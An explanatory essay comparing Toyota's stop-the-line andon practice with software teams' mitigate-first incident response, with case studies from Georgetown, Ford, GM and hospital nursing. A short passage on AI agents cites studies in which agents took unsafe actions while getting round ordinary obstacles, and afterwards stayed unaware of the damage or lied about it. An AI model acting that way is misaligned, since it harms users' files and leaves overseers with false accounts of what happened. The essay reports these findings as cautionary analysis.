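# Stop the line or restore service first: two norms for responding to errors

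## Two rules for the minutes after an error

Stop-the-line and mitigate-first are two norms for responding to an error in work that is still under way. Stop-the-line comes from manufacturing, especially Toyota. Work stops when nobody can fix a defect immediately, so that the defect isn't passed on or repeated. Mitigate-first comes from the engineers who run large online services. They reduce the harm to users before they look for the cause. Both norms are now also relevant to AI agents, which carry out tasks through software tools and sometimes make mistakes.

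Suppose a worker on a car assembly line drives the wrong bolt into a seat-belt anchor and notices the mistake as the car nears the end of the station. The worker pulls a cord, and a team leader comes over. If they can replace the bolt in the seconds that remain, the car moves on as usual. Otherwise, the line stops with the car still at the station, and they work out how the worker came to have the wrong bolt before restarting it.

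An engineer at an online shop releases a new version of the shop's software, and the payment page starts to show errors. The engineer tells colleagues that payments are failing and restores the previous version. Nobody looks for the fault in the new code until customers can pay again.

The two errors are much alike. In each case, someone made a mistake and noticed it soon after, when the car was already heading for the next station or the release for more servers. The factory held the work until people could explain the error, while the shop restored the page for customers before looking for an explanation.

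### The basic terms

The wrong bolt is a defect, which *Quality Assurance & Reliability*, an industrial engineers' glossary from IISE, defines as the "nonfulfilment of an intended usage requirement or reasonable expectation", including those concerning safety. A defect can sit in a product for years before it hurts anyone. The failing payment page is an incident, an unplanned event that is harming a service or its users and needs a response now. The new release had its defect before the engineer put it out, but the incident began when customers ran into it. Much of the difference between the two norms comes from when the defect is found, because a factory hopes to catch it before the customer does, while an online team often hears of it from the customer.

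Teams need a rule for when a problem counts as an incident. *Managing Incidents*, a chapter of Google's handbook on running large services, lists three conditions, any one of which is enough: the repair needs a second team, customers can see the outage, or an hour of concentrated analysis has not solved the problem.

A mitigation reduces present harm without necessarily removing its cause. In *Generic mitigations*, Mace (2020) calls a mitigation "generic" if it works on many kinds of outage and responders can use it without fully understanding the current one. The most common is returning to the previous software version. Containment is narrower because it stops damage from spreading but doesn't undo it. One of Mace's examples is quarantine, in which responders isolate a single user or stream of traffic so that the bug it triggers stops affecting everyone else.

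The two trades mean almost the same thing by "root cause." Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems* defines it as a defect in a software or human system that, once repaired, gives confidence that the same event won't happen again in the same way. The manufacturing glossary in Kent State University's *Lean Terminology* has nearly the same definition but adds that management must be able to fix the cause. An incident may have several root causes.

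Escalation means telling someone with the authority or skill to decide what happens next. A postmortem is a review that a team writes after restoring service. Google's *Postmortem Culture* lists its contents as the incident, its impact, the actions people took, the root causes and the steps intended to prevent a recurrence.

According to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes AI agents as systems that plan, reason and use tools to accomplish real-world tasks. Tool use matters here because an agent that makes a mistake may have deleted a folder, whereas a chatbot would have produced a wrong sentence.

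### Six acts in two orders

People who respond to an error do some or all of six things. They signal (tell someone else that something is wrong), halt the work that produced the error or would carry it further, and contain the damage. They also repair what is wrong, resume normal work, and explain the error by finding and recording its cause. Mitigation is not listed separately because it can be either containment, such as steering users away from broken machines, or a rough repair, such as putting the old version back.

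Stop-the-line is the practical side of what Toyota calls jidoka, loosely translated by the company as "automation with a human touch". *Applying the Jidoka concept to white-collar departments* (Manabe, Heller and Marinov, 2026) gives the steps in order: stop work when something abnormal occurs, determine the cause, take countermeasures, and resume. On an assembly line, stopping also contains the error, because a car that isn't moving can't carry a defect to the next station. Stopping as soon as a problem occurs also makes its causes clearer, according to the Lean Enterprise Institute's *Jidoka*.

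In practice the order is looser than that. AllAboutLean's *What Exactly Is Jidoka?* allows that the first fix after a stop need not be permanent, though a permanent one is better. The visitor's account of a Toyota plant tour also says only that people must resolve the problem before work resumes, not that they must remove its root cause. A team leader may replace the bolt, check the rest of the box, restart the line, and wait until the afternoon to find out how the supplier mixed two sizes.

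Under the mitigate-first rule, responders restore service before they look for the cause. Google's *Incident Response* sets out four steps: assess the impact, mitigate it, analyse the root cause, and, once the incident is over, fix that cause and write the postmortem. Responders therefore make a rough repair first and a proper one later. Mace argues for this order with a drawing of one outage on two timelines. In one, the responder applies a generic mitigation as soon as the alarm comes, which ends the harm to users. In the other, the harm continues while the responder investigates, designs the perfect fix and applies it. The drawing shows only a mitigation that works, and Mace admits that some don't. For example, a team that moves traffic away from one failing server after a bad release may see the same errors half an hour later, when the next server receives the release.

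| Act | Stop-the-line: the wrong bolt | Mitigate-first: the faulty release |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | First. The worker calls the team leader. | First. The engineer tells colleagues that payments are failing. |
| Halt | Next, if the two cannot solve the problem within the work cycle. | Next, but only the rollout. The shop stays open. |
| Contain | Together with the halt. The car stays where it is. | As early as possible, for instance by sending customers to servers that still work. |
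| Explain | Before the line restarts, at least far enough to choose a remedy. | After customers can pay again. |
| Repair | Once people know enough about the cause. | Twice: the old version goes back at once, and the lasting fix follows the explanation. |
| Resume | Last. | As soon as the rough repair works. |

### Where the usual summary goes wrong

People often put the contrast more crudely: the factory stops, while the software team fixes first and talks later. Both halves are wrong.

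Toyota itself has encouraged a simple view of the factory rule. Its European website, for example, briefly describes workers as having the power to stop the line. Lean Blog's *What Toyota's 1992 Booklet Says About Stopping the Line* (2026) quotes a fuller account from the company. Pulling the rope first calls for help, by lighting a numbered lamp and summoning a supervisor, while the line keeps moving to the end of the current job. The line stops there only if the worker and the helper have not solved the problem.

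An engineer who works alone on a repair and reports only at the end breaks the software rule. Google's *Incident Management Guide*, by Crume, Cepoi and colleagues, ranks keeping users, stakeholders and leaders informed during an incident as just as important as the technical mitigation. Google also tells its teams to declare incidents "early and often", because in its experience they resolve incidents faster when they manage them formally.

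Both norms, then, begin with a signal. They part over whether work continues and over when people look for the cause.

Even on the first of these, the two norms differ less than they seem to, because mitigate-first sometimes allows a halt. Google's *Effective Troubleshooting* tells responders to ignore the instinct to hunt for the root cause and to make the system work as well as it can, much as novice pilots learn to fly the aeroplane before diagnosing a fault. But the same passage recommends freezing the system if a bug may be corrupting data beyond recovery. Engineers keep a service up to limit harm, so they stop it when running it would do more harm than stopping.

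Mitigate-first lets responders restore service before they know what went wrong, but it does not let them resume the change that broke it, as a case from 2017 shows. A developer noticed that a new version of Google Assistant, the software behind Google Home speakers, was fetching voice-recognition data every 30 minutes instead of once a day. He stopped the release, which had reached 25% of users. His colleagues attributed the extra traffic to a known bug, which was not the main cause, then obtained a higher limit on requests to the servers and restarted the release. When it reached every device, on a Saturday, half of users' requests failed. Google's review observed that mitigation had stopped the harm three times, and that the team should have held the rollout after the first until it knew the cause. A Toyota team leader would take much the same view of restarting the change.

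### Silent repair

The worker could also have swapped the bolt without pulling the cord, and the engineer could have restored the old version and said nothing. This third course is silent repair, which means fixing an error without telling anyone. The car is sound and the payment page works, so nothing looks wrong. But if the box holds more bolts of the wrong size, the next shift will draw from it without knowing about the problem.

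Neither norm prescribes fixing an error silently. On Toyota's line, workers call for help before they try to fix a problem. At Google, a rollback by an on-call engineer is a common trigger for a postmortem, so even a quick, successful repair should be recorded in writing.

It is easy to see why a worker might keep quiet about a problem. Lean Blog explains that pulling the rope immediately lights a lamp with the station's number on it and brings a supervisor over, while the consequences of keeping quiet come later and fall on somebody else. Blame adds to the temptation, and Google warns that people stop reporting mistakes where managers shame them for making them.

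Unannounced repairs can also go wrong. Google gives a fictional but recognisable example in which an engineer named Malcolm hears of an outage from a colleague and deploys a change without consulting Mary, who is in charge of the troubleshooting. The servers restart with his change and crash. This was not quite a silent repair, since everyone knew about the original outage, but the hazard is the same because Mary is now troubleshooting a system that someone has changed without telling her.

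Not every slip needs an announcement. In the office version of jidoka that Manabe and colleagues studied, employees check their own work against set criteria and pass it on only when it meets them. Someone who corrects a wrong figure in a draft that nobody else has used is doing the job properly. Silence becomes a problem once the error has affected something other people rely on, or when its cause is likely to produce another.

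### Finding an error and causing one

In both opening examples, the person who noticed the error had also made it. Often someone else made it. For example, a worker finds a bolt that someone fitted wrongly three stations back, or an on-call engineer gets an alarm about a stranger's release. The formal rule changes little with who made the error. Manabe and colleagues state it in the same terms for a worker's own defects, saying that a product someone has made wrongly must not go on to the next process. But having made the error affects what the person knows, what they stand to lose and how far others should trust their next move.

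The person who caused an error usually knows the most about it. Google's *Emergency Response* describes a configuration change that made nearly all of the company's outward-facing systems crash repeatedly. The engineer who had made the change saw colleagues complaining about the internal network and reversed the change within five minutes, before knowing how widespread the damage was. The engineer then told the on-call engineers that the change was the likely cause. Some services took up to an hour to recover. Google attributes the quick reversal partly to luck, because the release process didn't require the engineer to watch the channels where colleagues were complaining.

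The same person has the strongest motive to say nothing. Google advises visibly rewarding people for doing the right thing, and gives this engineer as an example. His colleagues awarded him two bonuses for handling the incident quickly and calmly, and he got a huge round of applause when he discussed it at a company-wide meeting in 2014. Rewards don't solve another problem. Someone who has just caused an error was probably wrong about the system, and may plan the repair on the same wrong belief. Reversing their own last change is fairly safe if the reversal is complete and someone has tested it, but improvising a new fix is much riskier.

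An AI agent that finds an error can cause another within the same task. *Agent Meltdowns* (2026) documents agents that met ordinary obstacles, such as a missing file or an unreachable website, and did something unsafe while trying to get round them, with no attacker involved. The original faults were not urgent, and the harm came from the attempts to recover, so an agent that tries to repair every obstacle will sometimes turn a harmless defect into an incident.

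People also can't count on the agent to know that its role has changed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 207 incidents and exploits involving agents and files, reports that agents afterwards "remain unaware, apologize, or lie". An agent that is unaware of the damage can't signal it, and one that gives a false account deprives people of the knowledge that makes whoever caused the error useful.

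The kinds of errors agents have to repair are also changing. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) examines 42 incidents in which the people affected could get no effective repair. In 22 of them, which involved less autonomous systems, the problem was mostly something the system had said. In the other 20, it was something an agent had done. Toyota had a milder form of this difficulty when it began introducing jidoka into its offices in 2007. Manabe and colleagues report that it could not transfer its factory practices directly, mainly because office staff handle information rather than objects. When a production line stops, people can still reach the wrong bolt, but stopping an agent after it has sent a wrong email does not hold the email back. If the agent has started a deletion that runs without it, the deletion continues even after the agent goes idle.

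## Toyota's assembly line: a call for help that can become a stop

Stopping works well on an assembly line because the car stays where people can reach it. Toyota took the idea from weaving. In 1896 Sakichi Toyoda, the founder of the Toyota group, developed a power loom that stopped by itself when a thread broke. His automatic loom of 1924 let one person look after several machines, because a loom no longer kept making bad cloth after a thread broke. Toyota uses the word jidoka both for a machine that detects a fault and stops and for a worker who stops the line by hand. Its car factories adopted jidoka in the 1950s, in 1950 according to Toyota UK and in 1957 according to a timeline cited in Lean Blog's *Where Was Toyota's First Andon Cord?* The first andon, a signal that shows where on a line someone needs help, was probably on an engine machining line. It seems to have had a button and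 a delay between the call for help and the stop. A worker who expected to run out of time pressed the button, and a yellow lamp came on. If the team had not caught up by a set point, the lamp turned red and the line stopped.

### One pull of the cord

*The triumph of lean production* (Schifferes, 2007), a BBC report from Toyota's plant in Georgetown, Kentucky, describes one such call. Laura Wilshire, a worker there, found a problem with a seat-belt fitting on a Camry and pulled a cord. Five colleagues gathered, saw why the fitting had not screwed in properly, and fixed it. Schifferes wrote that the pull stopped the line, and Toyota UK's *Andon*, a short guide for the public, gives the same impression. When a reader objected that Georgetown's own website described a call for help, Toyota replied that both accounts were essentially correct, because a call for help can lead to a stop.

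At Georgetown the cord is a rope that runs along each line just above the workers' heads. According to the plant's online tour, quoted in Miller's *How Many Times Do You Pull the Andon Cord Each Day?*, workers pull it when they can't keep up, have a problem with parts or quality, or need their team leader's help for any reason. A pull plays a tune and lights the station's number. The team leader, an hourly-paid worker who looks after a handful of others, hears the tune, checks the number and goes to the station.

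When a worker pulls the cord, the light turns yellow. The leader then has between 5 and 30 seconds to prevent a stop, according to *The Toyota Way Fieldbook*, a manual by Liker and Meier cited in Lean Blog's *No, One Toyota Worker Can’t Stop the Whole Factory*. In that time, the line reaches the end of the work cycle, which Toyota calls the fixed position. By then, the leader must have helped solve the problem and pulled the cord a second time, which turns the board green again.

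One of the best records of the Georgetown plant is *操業開始から11年目のトヨタ自動車ケンタッキー工場（TMMK）* (Suzuki [鈴木], 2019), a Japanese scholar's notes from a visit in March 1999, the plant's eleventh year. By then, the first of its two assembly lines had been completing a car every 55 seconds for seven years. Suppose a worker on this line notices, 35 seconds into the job, that a seat-belt bolt has gone in crooked. Apart from the 55-second cycle, the times in this example are invented, but they fit the reported window.

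| Seconds since the car arrived | If a new bolt is enough | If the thread in the anchor is damaged |
|---|---|---|
| 35 | The worker pulls the cord. The lamp turns yellow, the tune plays, and the line keeps moving. | The same. |
| 42 | The team leader arrives and takes the bolt out. | The leader takes the bolt out and sees the damage. |
| 52 | The new bolt is in. The leader pulls the cord again, and the board turns green. | They are still cutting a new thread. |
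| 55 | The car moves on to the next station. | The line stops with the car at the end of the station. |
| 95 | The next car is well into the station. | The bolt is in. The leader pulls the cord, and the line restarts 40 seconds late. |

The worker in the table pulled the cord with 20 seconds left before the line would stop. A pull at second 25 would have left 30 seconds, and a pull at second 50 only 5. After a pull at second 53, nobody could have arrived in time, and the line would have stopped even for a trivial fault. It is therefore better to call early, before being sure. According to Lean Blog's *What Is an Andon Cord?*, Toyota expects workers to pull the cord even if they only suspect a problem.

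The worker's pull will stop the line unless someone cancels it first. If the team leader is away or slow to respond, the line stops and the defect stays at the station. If Toyota had required the leader to come and order the stop, the defect would have moved down the line whenever the leader was absent.

Toyota team leaders sometimes let a known defect continue down the line. Flinchbaugh (1998), in *Implementing Lean Manufacturing Through Factory Design*, an MIT thesis based on work at Chrysler, describes how a leader decides on arrival whether to solve the problem in the station or tag the car for repair after it leaves the line. Some problems take a few seconds to fix, some need a stop of one or two cycles, and some would take hours.

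### Why the line waits for the end of the job

When the worker with the crooked bolt pulls the cord, people at the other stations are in the middle of their own jobs. One may have tightened two bolts out of four, and another may have a hose in place but no clamp on it. If the line stopped immediately, they would all have to break off and remember where they were whenever it restarted. The Lean Enterprise Institute's *Andon* explains that the line stops at the fixed position because an interruption in the middle of a job can lead people to assemble something wrongly. At the end of a cycle, everyone has finished their work on one car and has not begun the next, so stopping then for one defect is much less likely to cause others.

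Restarting also takes time. Lean Blog borrows Liker and Meier's comparison to cars at a traffic light, which set off one by one when the light turns green. People on a stopped segment likewise need a moment to get back in step, and Toyota sounds an alarm to tell them that the line is about to move. Solving a problem within the cycle avoids the restart.

The delay is acceptable because a crooked bolt does no harm while the car is still at the station, but it would be dangerous if a worker's sleeve had caught in the conveyor. Lean Blog notes that plants have other stop mechanisms and warns against generalising from a single diagram.

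### How a stop stays local

When a Toyota worker pulls the cord, it usually stops only part of one assembly line, not the whole factory as people often say. Toyota divides the line into segments and keeps a buffer of a few slowly moving cars between each segment and the next. When one segment stops, the next one keeps working on the cars from the buffer.

A short calculation shows how much the division matters. Flinchbaugh, in *Use of a Queueing Model to Design a Lean System*, a class exercise drawn from the thesis, takes from Toyota data a figure of about 550 jobs completed at a station for each andon call that ends in a line stop. The chance that a given station stops the line in a given cycle is then *p* = 1/550, or about 0.2%. If *n* stations share one conveyor, and one station's trouble doesn't make another's more likely, the chance that at least one of them stops it is

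1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The exercise uses segments of 33 stations, which Flinchbaugh describes as roughly the size of Toyota's. The chance that such a segment stops in a given cycle is about 6%, or one stop every 16 minutes at Georgetown's pace. Georgetown's first line had between 280 and 290 stations before Toyota lengthened it in 1998. If all of them had shared a single conveyor with no buffers, the chance would have been about 40%, even though each worker caused a stop only about once a shift. The calculation assumes that stations fail independently, whereas in a real factory one bad batch of parts can cause problems at several stations at once. But the difference between 6% and 40% is large enough that a substantial difference would remain even if these estimates were well off.

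How long a buffer lasts depends on how many cars are in it. At Georgetown, Suzuki found between one and four cars at some joints and between eight and fourteen at others, because segments differed in how often and how long they stopped. At 55 seconds a car, a buffer of four lasts under four minutes and one of fourteen nearly thirteen. Lean Blog, again following Liker and Meier, puts the total at no more than about ten minutes, so the two accounts roughly agree. The segment before the stopped one, by contrast, can keep working only while the buffer between them has room for more cars.

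Larger buffers would isolate the segments better, but Toyota keeps them small. Flinchbaugh explains that having more cars between segments ties up more money in unfinished work, creates more chances to damage a car while it waits, and makes problems harder to solve. For example, if a team learns of a fault ten cars later, it has ten cars to check.

Buffers of this size can't absorb a serious breakdown. In 1999 the departments that supplied Georgetown's assembly lines still had a failure lasting more than 30 minutes about once a week. In 1997, repeated faults on the body-welding line sometimes left the assembly line with nothing to build. Assembly workers hadn't caused these stoppages by pulling a cord, and they couldn't have fixed the faults behind them.

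### How often workers pull, and how often the line stops

Published counts of cord pulls at Georgetown differ widely. Schifferes reported for the BBC that workers pulled the cord 2,000 times a week, compared with twice a week at a new Ford truck plant in Michigan. Miller quotes Georgetown's online tour as giving 5,000 pulls a day, when the plant was building 2,000 vehicles a day. Over a five-day week, that makes 25,000 pulls, more than twelve times the BBC's figure.

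The two figures can't both describe the same thing in the same period, and the tour's seems to fit the other evidence better. Georgetown had two assembly lines and ran two shifts. Spread evenly, the tour's 5,000 pulls a day is 1,250 per line per shift, or four or five from each station. The BBC's figure is about 100 per line per shift, or one from each station every three shifts. But if a station goes 550 jobs between stops, a line of about 285 stations stops some 250 times a shift, which is more than the BBC's figure for pulls. Either the plant had improved enormously by 2007, or the BBC's figure covered only part of it, or the figure was too low. The tour's figure doesn't have this problem, though Toyota had no reason to give visitors a low number when describing how readily its workers ask for help.

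Estimates also differ on how many pulls lead to a stop, though all of them imply that most do not. Flinchbaugh gives one in six as typical for Toyota. Kazuhiro Mishina's Harvard Business School case on the Georgetown plant, *Toyota Motor Manufacturing, U.S.A., Inc.*, puts it at about one in twelve. At the tour's 5,000 pulls a day, that would mean between 400 and 850 stops a day across both lines. Lean Blog describes frequent calls and one stop on a line watched from a gallery in Toyota City in 2012, which is consistent with either estimate.

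The stops that do happen must be short. Toyota measures them with the run ratio, the share of scheduled running time in which a line actually runs. A Georgetown line that ran for 15 hours a day without a stop would have built 981 cars and had a run ratio of 100%. In 1999 the assembly lines had run ratios of 96% or 97%, so they lost roughly half an hour a day. If a segment stopped every 16 minutes, as in the calculation above, the average stop would have lasted about half a minute. This estimate is rough because the two figures come from different years, but it is far shorter than the popular picture of a whole factory waiting for an answer would suggest.

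However, a high run ratio does not prove that a line is good. Toyota could raise the ratio by giving each worker less to do, because people with time to spare make fewer mistakes, and workers could raise it by not pulling the cord. Ohno, the engineer who built much of Toyota's production system, reportedly believed that a line that never stopped was either extremely good or extremely bad.

### The seats at Georgetown, 1992

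The Georgetown plant made an exception to this rule for seats. Mishina's case is set in 1992, when some of the seats that reached the final assembly line were defective. Ordinarily, the line would have stopped at the end of the cycle unless the team had fixed the problem. Instead, the team let the car continue, workers further down the line finished building it, and the seat was repaired only after the car came off the line.

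The case gives three reasons for not stopping the line: people in final assembly already knew about the seat problem, they could complete the rest of the car without a good seat in it, and a stop seemed too expensive given how long it took to get a replacement.

Lost production is a strong argument against stopping the line to wait for a seat. A team leader who arrives in seven seconds can replace a bolt, but a new seat has to be delivered. Waiting an hour for it would have kept the plant from building about 65 cars in order to fix one. Even the largest buffer that Suzuki later counted held only fourteen cars, too few to cover a stop that long. Georgetown may not have had those buffers yet, because Suzuki traces the divided line to two plants in Japan, one of which opened only in December 1992. He says that Toyota copied it elsewhere afterwards.

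Finishing the car first was also defensible. Lean Blog reports that Toyota weighs such cases one by one. A faulty wiring harness deep inside the body has to stop the car early because workers can't easily reach it later. They may be able to fix a steering wheel at the end of the line, and a seat is much more like a steering wheel than a harness.

The weak point was the belief that everyone already knew about the problem, when they knew only that seats were bad, not why. At Toyota, every pull leads to some problem-solving, and a tally of the causes shows which faults recur and need a more thorough investigation. Flinchbaugh argues that the best chance of finding a cause is on the line as the problem occurs. For example, a seat may arrive broken, or it may break as a worker fits it. People at the station can tell which happened because someone has just seen the part come out of its packing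 or heard it snap. In a repair area some hours later, the two seats look the same, but the first calls for a talk with the supplier and the second for a change in the job or the design.

The exception also made the problem harder to see. Everyone in the building notices when the line stops, but a finished car that needs a seat looks like output. These cars still took up space and labour, and the repairs may have been worse than work done on the line. Flinchbaugh notes that the quality of repair work tends to be lower because plants have less control over it than over work at a station.

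Meanwhile the run ratio fell from 95% to 85%, a loss of about 45 cars a shift. The fall can't be blamed directly on the seats or on the decision to let them through, because the ratio reflects the time the line stands still, and a car that goes on with a bad seat doesn't stop the line. Still, managers had accepted defective cars to keep the line moving, and the exception failed to protect production.

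Stopping the line holds the car until it is sound, and it also brings people to the fault while the evidence is fresh. With seats, only holding the car reduced output much, so they might have done better to keep a brief stop for investigation. A team could have stopped for a minute at each bad seat, or at every fifth one, written down what was wrong and when it had happened, and then tagged the car and let it go. The plant would have built a few fewer cars a shift, and managers would have had a list of causes.

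In effect, the plant had adopted mitigate-first for one part, the seat, but without the postmortem that should follow. The routine for a bad seat ended once the car had a good one, and the search for a cause began only if a manager decided to start it.

### What has to be in place first

Liker and Meier advise companies not to install a stop-the-line system until they have people who can answer the calls. Toyota had also made its process stable beforehand. Stability matters because, by the formula for line segments, a segment of 33 stations would stop in about half of all cycles if each station stopped the line once in 50 jobs instead of once in 550. Team leaders would be too busy to answer most calls within the cycle, and each late answer would stop the line again.

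When a plant first adopts the cord, downtime goes up before it comes down, because problems that people used to fix after the car left the line now stop the line. According to Flinchbaugh, giving up the cord is the quickest way to get the old output back, and in the first days that looks like the right decision to managers. The benefit comes only after people have solved enough of the problems that the cord exposed. In his account, whether a plant gets that far depends on how quickly its teams can solve problems and on whether managers ease the pressure for output in the meantime.

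Georgetown itself needed slack to keep its line steady. Before 1999 the assembly run ratio was stuck between 90% and 93%. In 1998, after a rise in repetitive strain injuries, Toyota added 20 stations to the first line and hired people to fill them, so each worker had less to do in each 55-second cycle. The ratio rose to 96% or 97%. The plant was no more efficient per worker, since the extra cars only made up for the extra wages, but its managers and teams gained confidence from seeing the line run more steadily. Suzuki reports that Toyota's Japanese staff thought the real test would come when the plant removed the 20 stations.

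The second requirement is a team leader who is close by and free to come. Georgetown had one for every 4.3 workers in 1999, and Toyota's Tsutsumi plant in Japan had one for every 4.7. Lean Blog's count in Toyota City in 2012 was roughly one for every eight. To an accountant, many leaders look idle for much of the day, and a manager will be tempted to give them production jobs. Takehiko Harada, whose book on Ohno is Lean Blog's main source for the history of the andon, warned against this. A leader who is fitting someone else's parts when the lamp comes on arrives late, and the caller falls further behind. When no lamp is lit, the leader should be investigating the causes of earlier calls.

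Toyota has not always followed this advice. In the 1990s it followed a fashion for flatter organisations and abolished the team leader's post in its Japanese plants, then restored it in the 2000s. Its plants abroad kept their team leaders throughout, but those leaders had to stand in for absent workers, and at Georgetown 12% of the factory workforce was absent on an average day.

A team leader who is free to answer a call must also know the job. Toyota wants each leader to be able to do every job in the team, plus the last job of the team before and the first job of the team after. Georgetown had not achieved this by 1999. Assembly was the least popular department, and under the plant's seniority rules experienced people moved out of it as soon as they could. Team leaders on the night shift typically had only one or two years in the post. If a leader takes 40 seconds to see a problem that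 a veteran would see in 10, many calls that a second pull could have ended will stop the line.

Finally, somebody at the station has to be able to see the defect. To help with this, Toyota groups each worker's tasks so that they end with a quality check, and it connects some electric screwdrivers to a red lamp that warns of loose screws. Even so, inspectors at Georgetown in 1999 were finding between 1.2 and 1.5 faults per finished car, compared with 0.2 or 0.3 at Tsutsumi. Most were forgotten steps and wrongly fitted parts, which are the kinds of error workers are supposed to pull the cord for. Each had passed the worker who made it and everyone further down the line, either because nobody pulled the cord or because nobody fixed the fault after the pull. Georgetown was still one of the best plants in North America by the number of faults that customers found later, so inspection and repair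 at the end of the line accounted for some of the quality that people usually credit to the cord.

Workers cannot see some defects at any station. If an engineer has specified a seat-belt anchor that is too weak, the worker still fits the right bolt to the right torque, so the lamp stays off and the car moves on after 55 seconds.

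## Ford's unused cords and nurses' quiet workarounds

A worker can also see a defect, have a cord within reach and not pull it. Schifferes reported in 2007 that workers at Ford's new truck plant in Dearborn, Michigan, pulled the cord twice a week. A shortage of defects can't explain so few pulls. If the plant had, for illustration, 200 stations and built 4,000 trucks a week, its workers would have done 800,000 jobs and asked for help with two of them. A Toyota station needed an actual stop about once in 550 jobs.

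### The team leaders at Dearborn

Schifferes attributed the silence to generations of mistrust between the shop floor and managers. Jeffrey Liker, who co-wrote *The Toyota Way Fieldbook*, thinks this is right but incomplete. According to his account, which was later added to Lean Blog's *2,000 vs. 2* (2007), Ford worked with former Toyota people for a couple of years before the plant opened. It also created team leaders, trained in problem-solving and free of production work, so that someone could respond when a worker pulled the cord. Ford's finance department then looked at Kentucky Truck, a sister plant that built the same trucks without such leaders. It told Dearborn that it would compare the two plants' output and quality, and eliminate the role if the leaders didn't prove their value. Ford eventually eliminated the role.

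The leaders would have found that test hard to pass. Their wages appear in the accounts from the first week, but the savings from the defects they prevent are harder to see, because they come from repairs that never have to be made. The leaders also can't prevent many defects unless workers call them. If workers don't trust the cord, the leaders have little to do, and an accountant can fairly conclude that the plant doesn't need them. Once they have gone, nobody comes when a worker pulls the cord, so workers have good reason not to pull it. Mistrust and the finance department's threat could therefore each have made the other worse.

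Liker also blames Ford's seniority system, under which workers bid for jobs and bumped one another out of them. He believes Dearborn's approach would have worked with more time and better conditions, but admits he can't prove it. He also doesn't say when the leaders' role ended. If the leaders were still there when workers were pulling the cord only twice a week, mistrust probably did more than the loss of the leaders to keep workers from pulling it.

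Whether Ford has improved since then is unclear. For Lean Blog's *Did Ford's Andon Cord Problem Ever Get Fixed?* (2026), Mark Graban asked former Ford managers and specialists. Most told him that people stopped hiding problems under Alan Mulally, who ran the company from 2006 to 2014, but that much of the gain had since been lost. Almost all of them had left between 2003 and 2008, so they knew about the later years mostly from others. Graban also read roughly sixty anonymous reviews by workers at three Ford sites for Lean Blog's *Thirty Years Later, "Keep the Line Running" Is Still the Message* (2026). In one, posted from Louisville in December 2025, a worker complained that only numbers mattered and that "the line doesn't stop." Graban warns that such reviews can't establish how a plant runs.

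The same post includes an example from Hino, a truck maker that Toyota controlled. In 2019 a Hino worker wrote that team leaders at the company's West Virginia plant were usually covering someone else's station and couldn't step in to help.

A plant that avoids short stops may have to make a long one later. In July 2024 Carlos Tavares, then head of the carmaker Stellantis, told analysts that too many of its American vehicles needed rework, and named the Sterling Heights plant, which builds Ram pickups. He said that when the backlog grew large enough, the company had to stop the main plant to clear it.

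### General Motors learns the rule once

General Motors used to have a rule that the line never stopped. According to a transcript of the radio programme This American Life, quoted on the website inks, the reasoning was that workers didn't want to work and would stop the line all the time if they could. Hundreds of cars with missing or wrongly fitted parts stood in the lots around the plants.

GM's plant in Fremont, California, had some of the company's worst quality. Absenteeism ran above 20%, and workers went on wildcat strikes and sometimes sabotaged cars. GM closed the plant, then reopened it in 1984 as a joint venture with Toyota called NUMMI. Shook (2010), who worked for Toyota on the preparations, recalls in *How to Change a Culture* that some GM colleagues asked whether Toyota really meant to give these workers the right to stop the line. Toyota replied that it meant to give them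 the obligation to stop it whenever they found a problem. In return, managers promised workers that a team leader would help them quickly, as at Toyota's own plants.

Shook says that within a year, with the same workers, Fremont's quality went from GM's worst to its best and absenteeism fell to 2%. He concludes that managers should change what people do and let their attitudes follow, and he gives the cord as the best example.

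The cord doesn't fully explain this result. NUMMI sent everyone in a supervisory job, including team leaders, to Toyota City for at least two weeks. When sales fell in the late 1980s and the plant had several hundred more workers than it needed, managers committed in the union contract to cutting operating hours and their own bonuses before laying anyone off. People who feel secure in their jobs have less to lose by admitting a mistake. The early figures also didn't fully hold up, since the Los Angeles Times (1990) put NUMMI's absenteeism at 6%. Labor Notes' *'This American Life' on Auto Workers* rejects the success story altogether. It argues that Toyota's system taught managers to cut jobs into smaller, more repetitive pieces and wore workers out, though workers who suffered from the pace could well have welcomed the cord.

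GM then tried the Japanese system at Van Nuys, near Los Angeles. According to *General Motors Introduces Team Concept*, the plant began using it in May 1987, with the local union hotly divided over the plan. Larry Spiegel, who had worked at NUMMI and helped with the launch, recalled in an interview quoted by Lean Blog (2010) that too many people were convinced they didn't need to change. GM had already closed the Fremont plant, but at Van Nuys it had only threatened to close the plant, and workers didn't believe it would.

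Van Nuys workers also got no trips to Japan (Lean Blog, 2015), so they had to take managers' word that anyone who stopped the line would get help. Within about a year they voted down a work-sharing plan, a result that the Los Angeles Times' *The Team Lost* called a win for seniority over teamwork. By 1990 an industry analyst saw only "marginal" improvement in the plant's quality, and 17% of its workers were absent on a typical day. GM closed the plant in 1992.

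### Nurses who run out of linen

Hospital nurses often can't stop work when something goes wrong, because the patient still needs care. *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures* (Tucker and Edmondson, 2003) describes what nurses do instead, based on 239 hours of observing 26 nurses at nine American hospitals and later interviews with 12 nurses. Tucker and Edmondson chose eight of the hospitals for their reputation for excellent nursing. The exception was the first hospital, which supplied about a third of the hours.

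Of the 194 failures observed, 28 were errors, meaning tasks that somebody did wrongly or unnecessarily. For example, one nurse forgot a patient's medicines for a whole shift. The other 166 were problems, in which something the nurse needed was missing, late or broken, or something got in the way. At that rate, a nurse meets five or six problems in an eight-hour shift. Most happened because information or materials weren't passed to the nurse properly, and several of the nurses interviewed blamed other departments.

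In 93% of the problems, or roughly 154 of the 166, the nurse did only what was necessary to continue the patient's care, without looking into the cause or telling anyone who might remove it. Nurses did more than this only 7% of the time, even though Tucker and Edmondson counted any act that drew attention to the problem.

One night an oncology nurse ran out of clean linen, so she walked to another unit and took several sets, so that her colleagues would have enough too. This took a few minutes and cost almost nothing, whereas nurses at other hospitals described sending for linen by taxi. Her patients got clean beds, and she felt good about it, as did most nurses who discussed such workarounds in interviews. With several patients waiting, getting the linen first seems like the right choice.

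The laundry still didn't know that it had sent too little, and the second unit was now short as well. Its nurses might have gone looking in a third. Tucker and Edmondson calculated that nurses lost an average of 33 minutes a shift to coping with failures that the hospital could have removed, or about five or six minutes per failure. They estimated that this lost nursing time cost a 200-bed hospital $256,000 a year. Some failures had more serious consequences, and one patient spent an extra night in intensive care because medicine needed to prepare for a procedure arrived too late.

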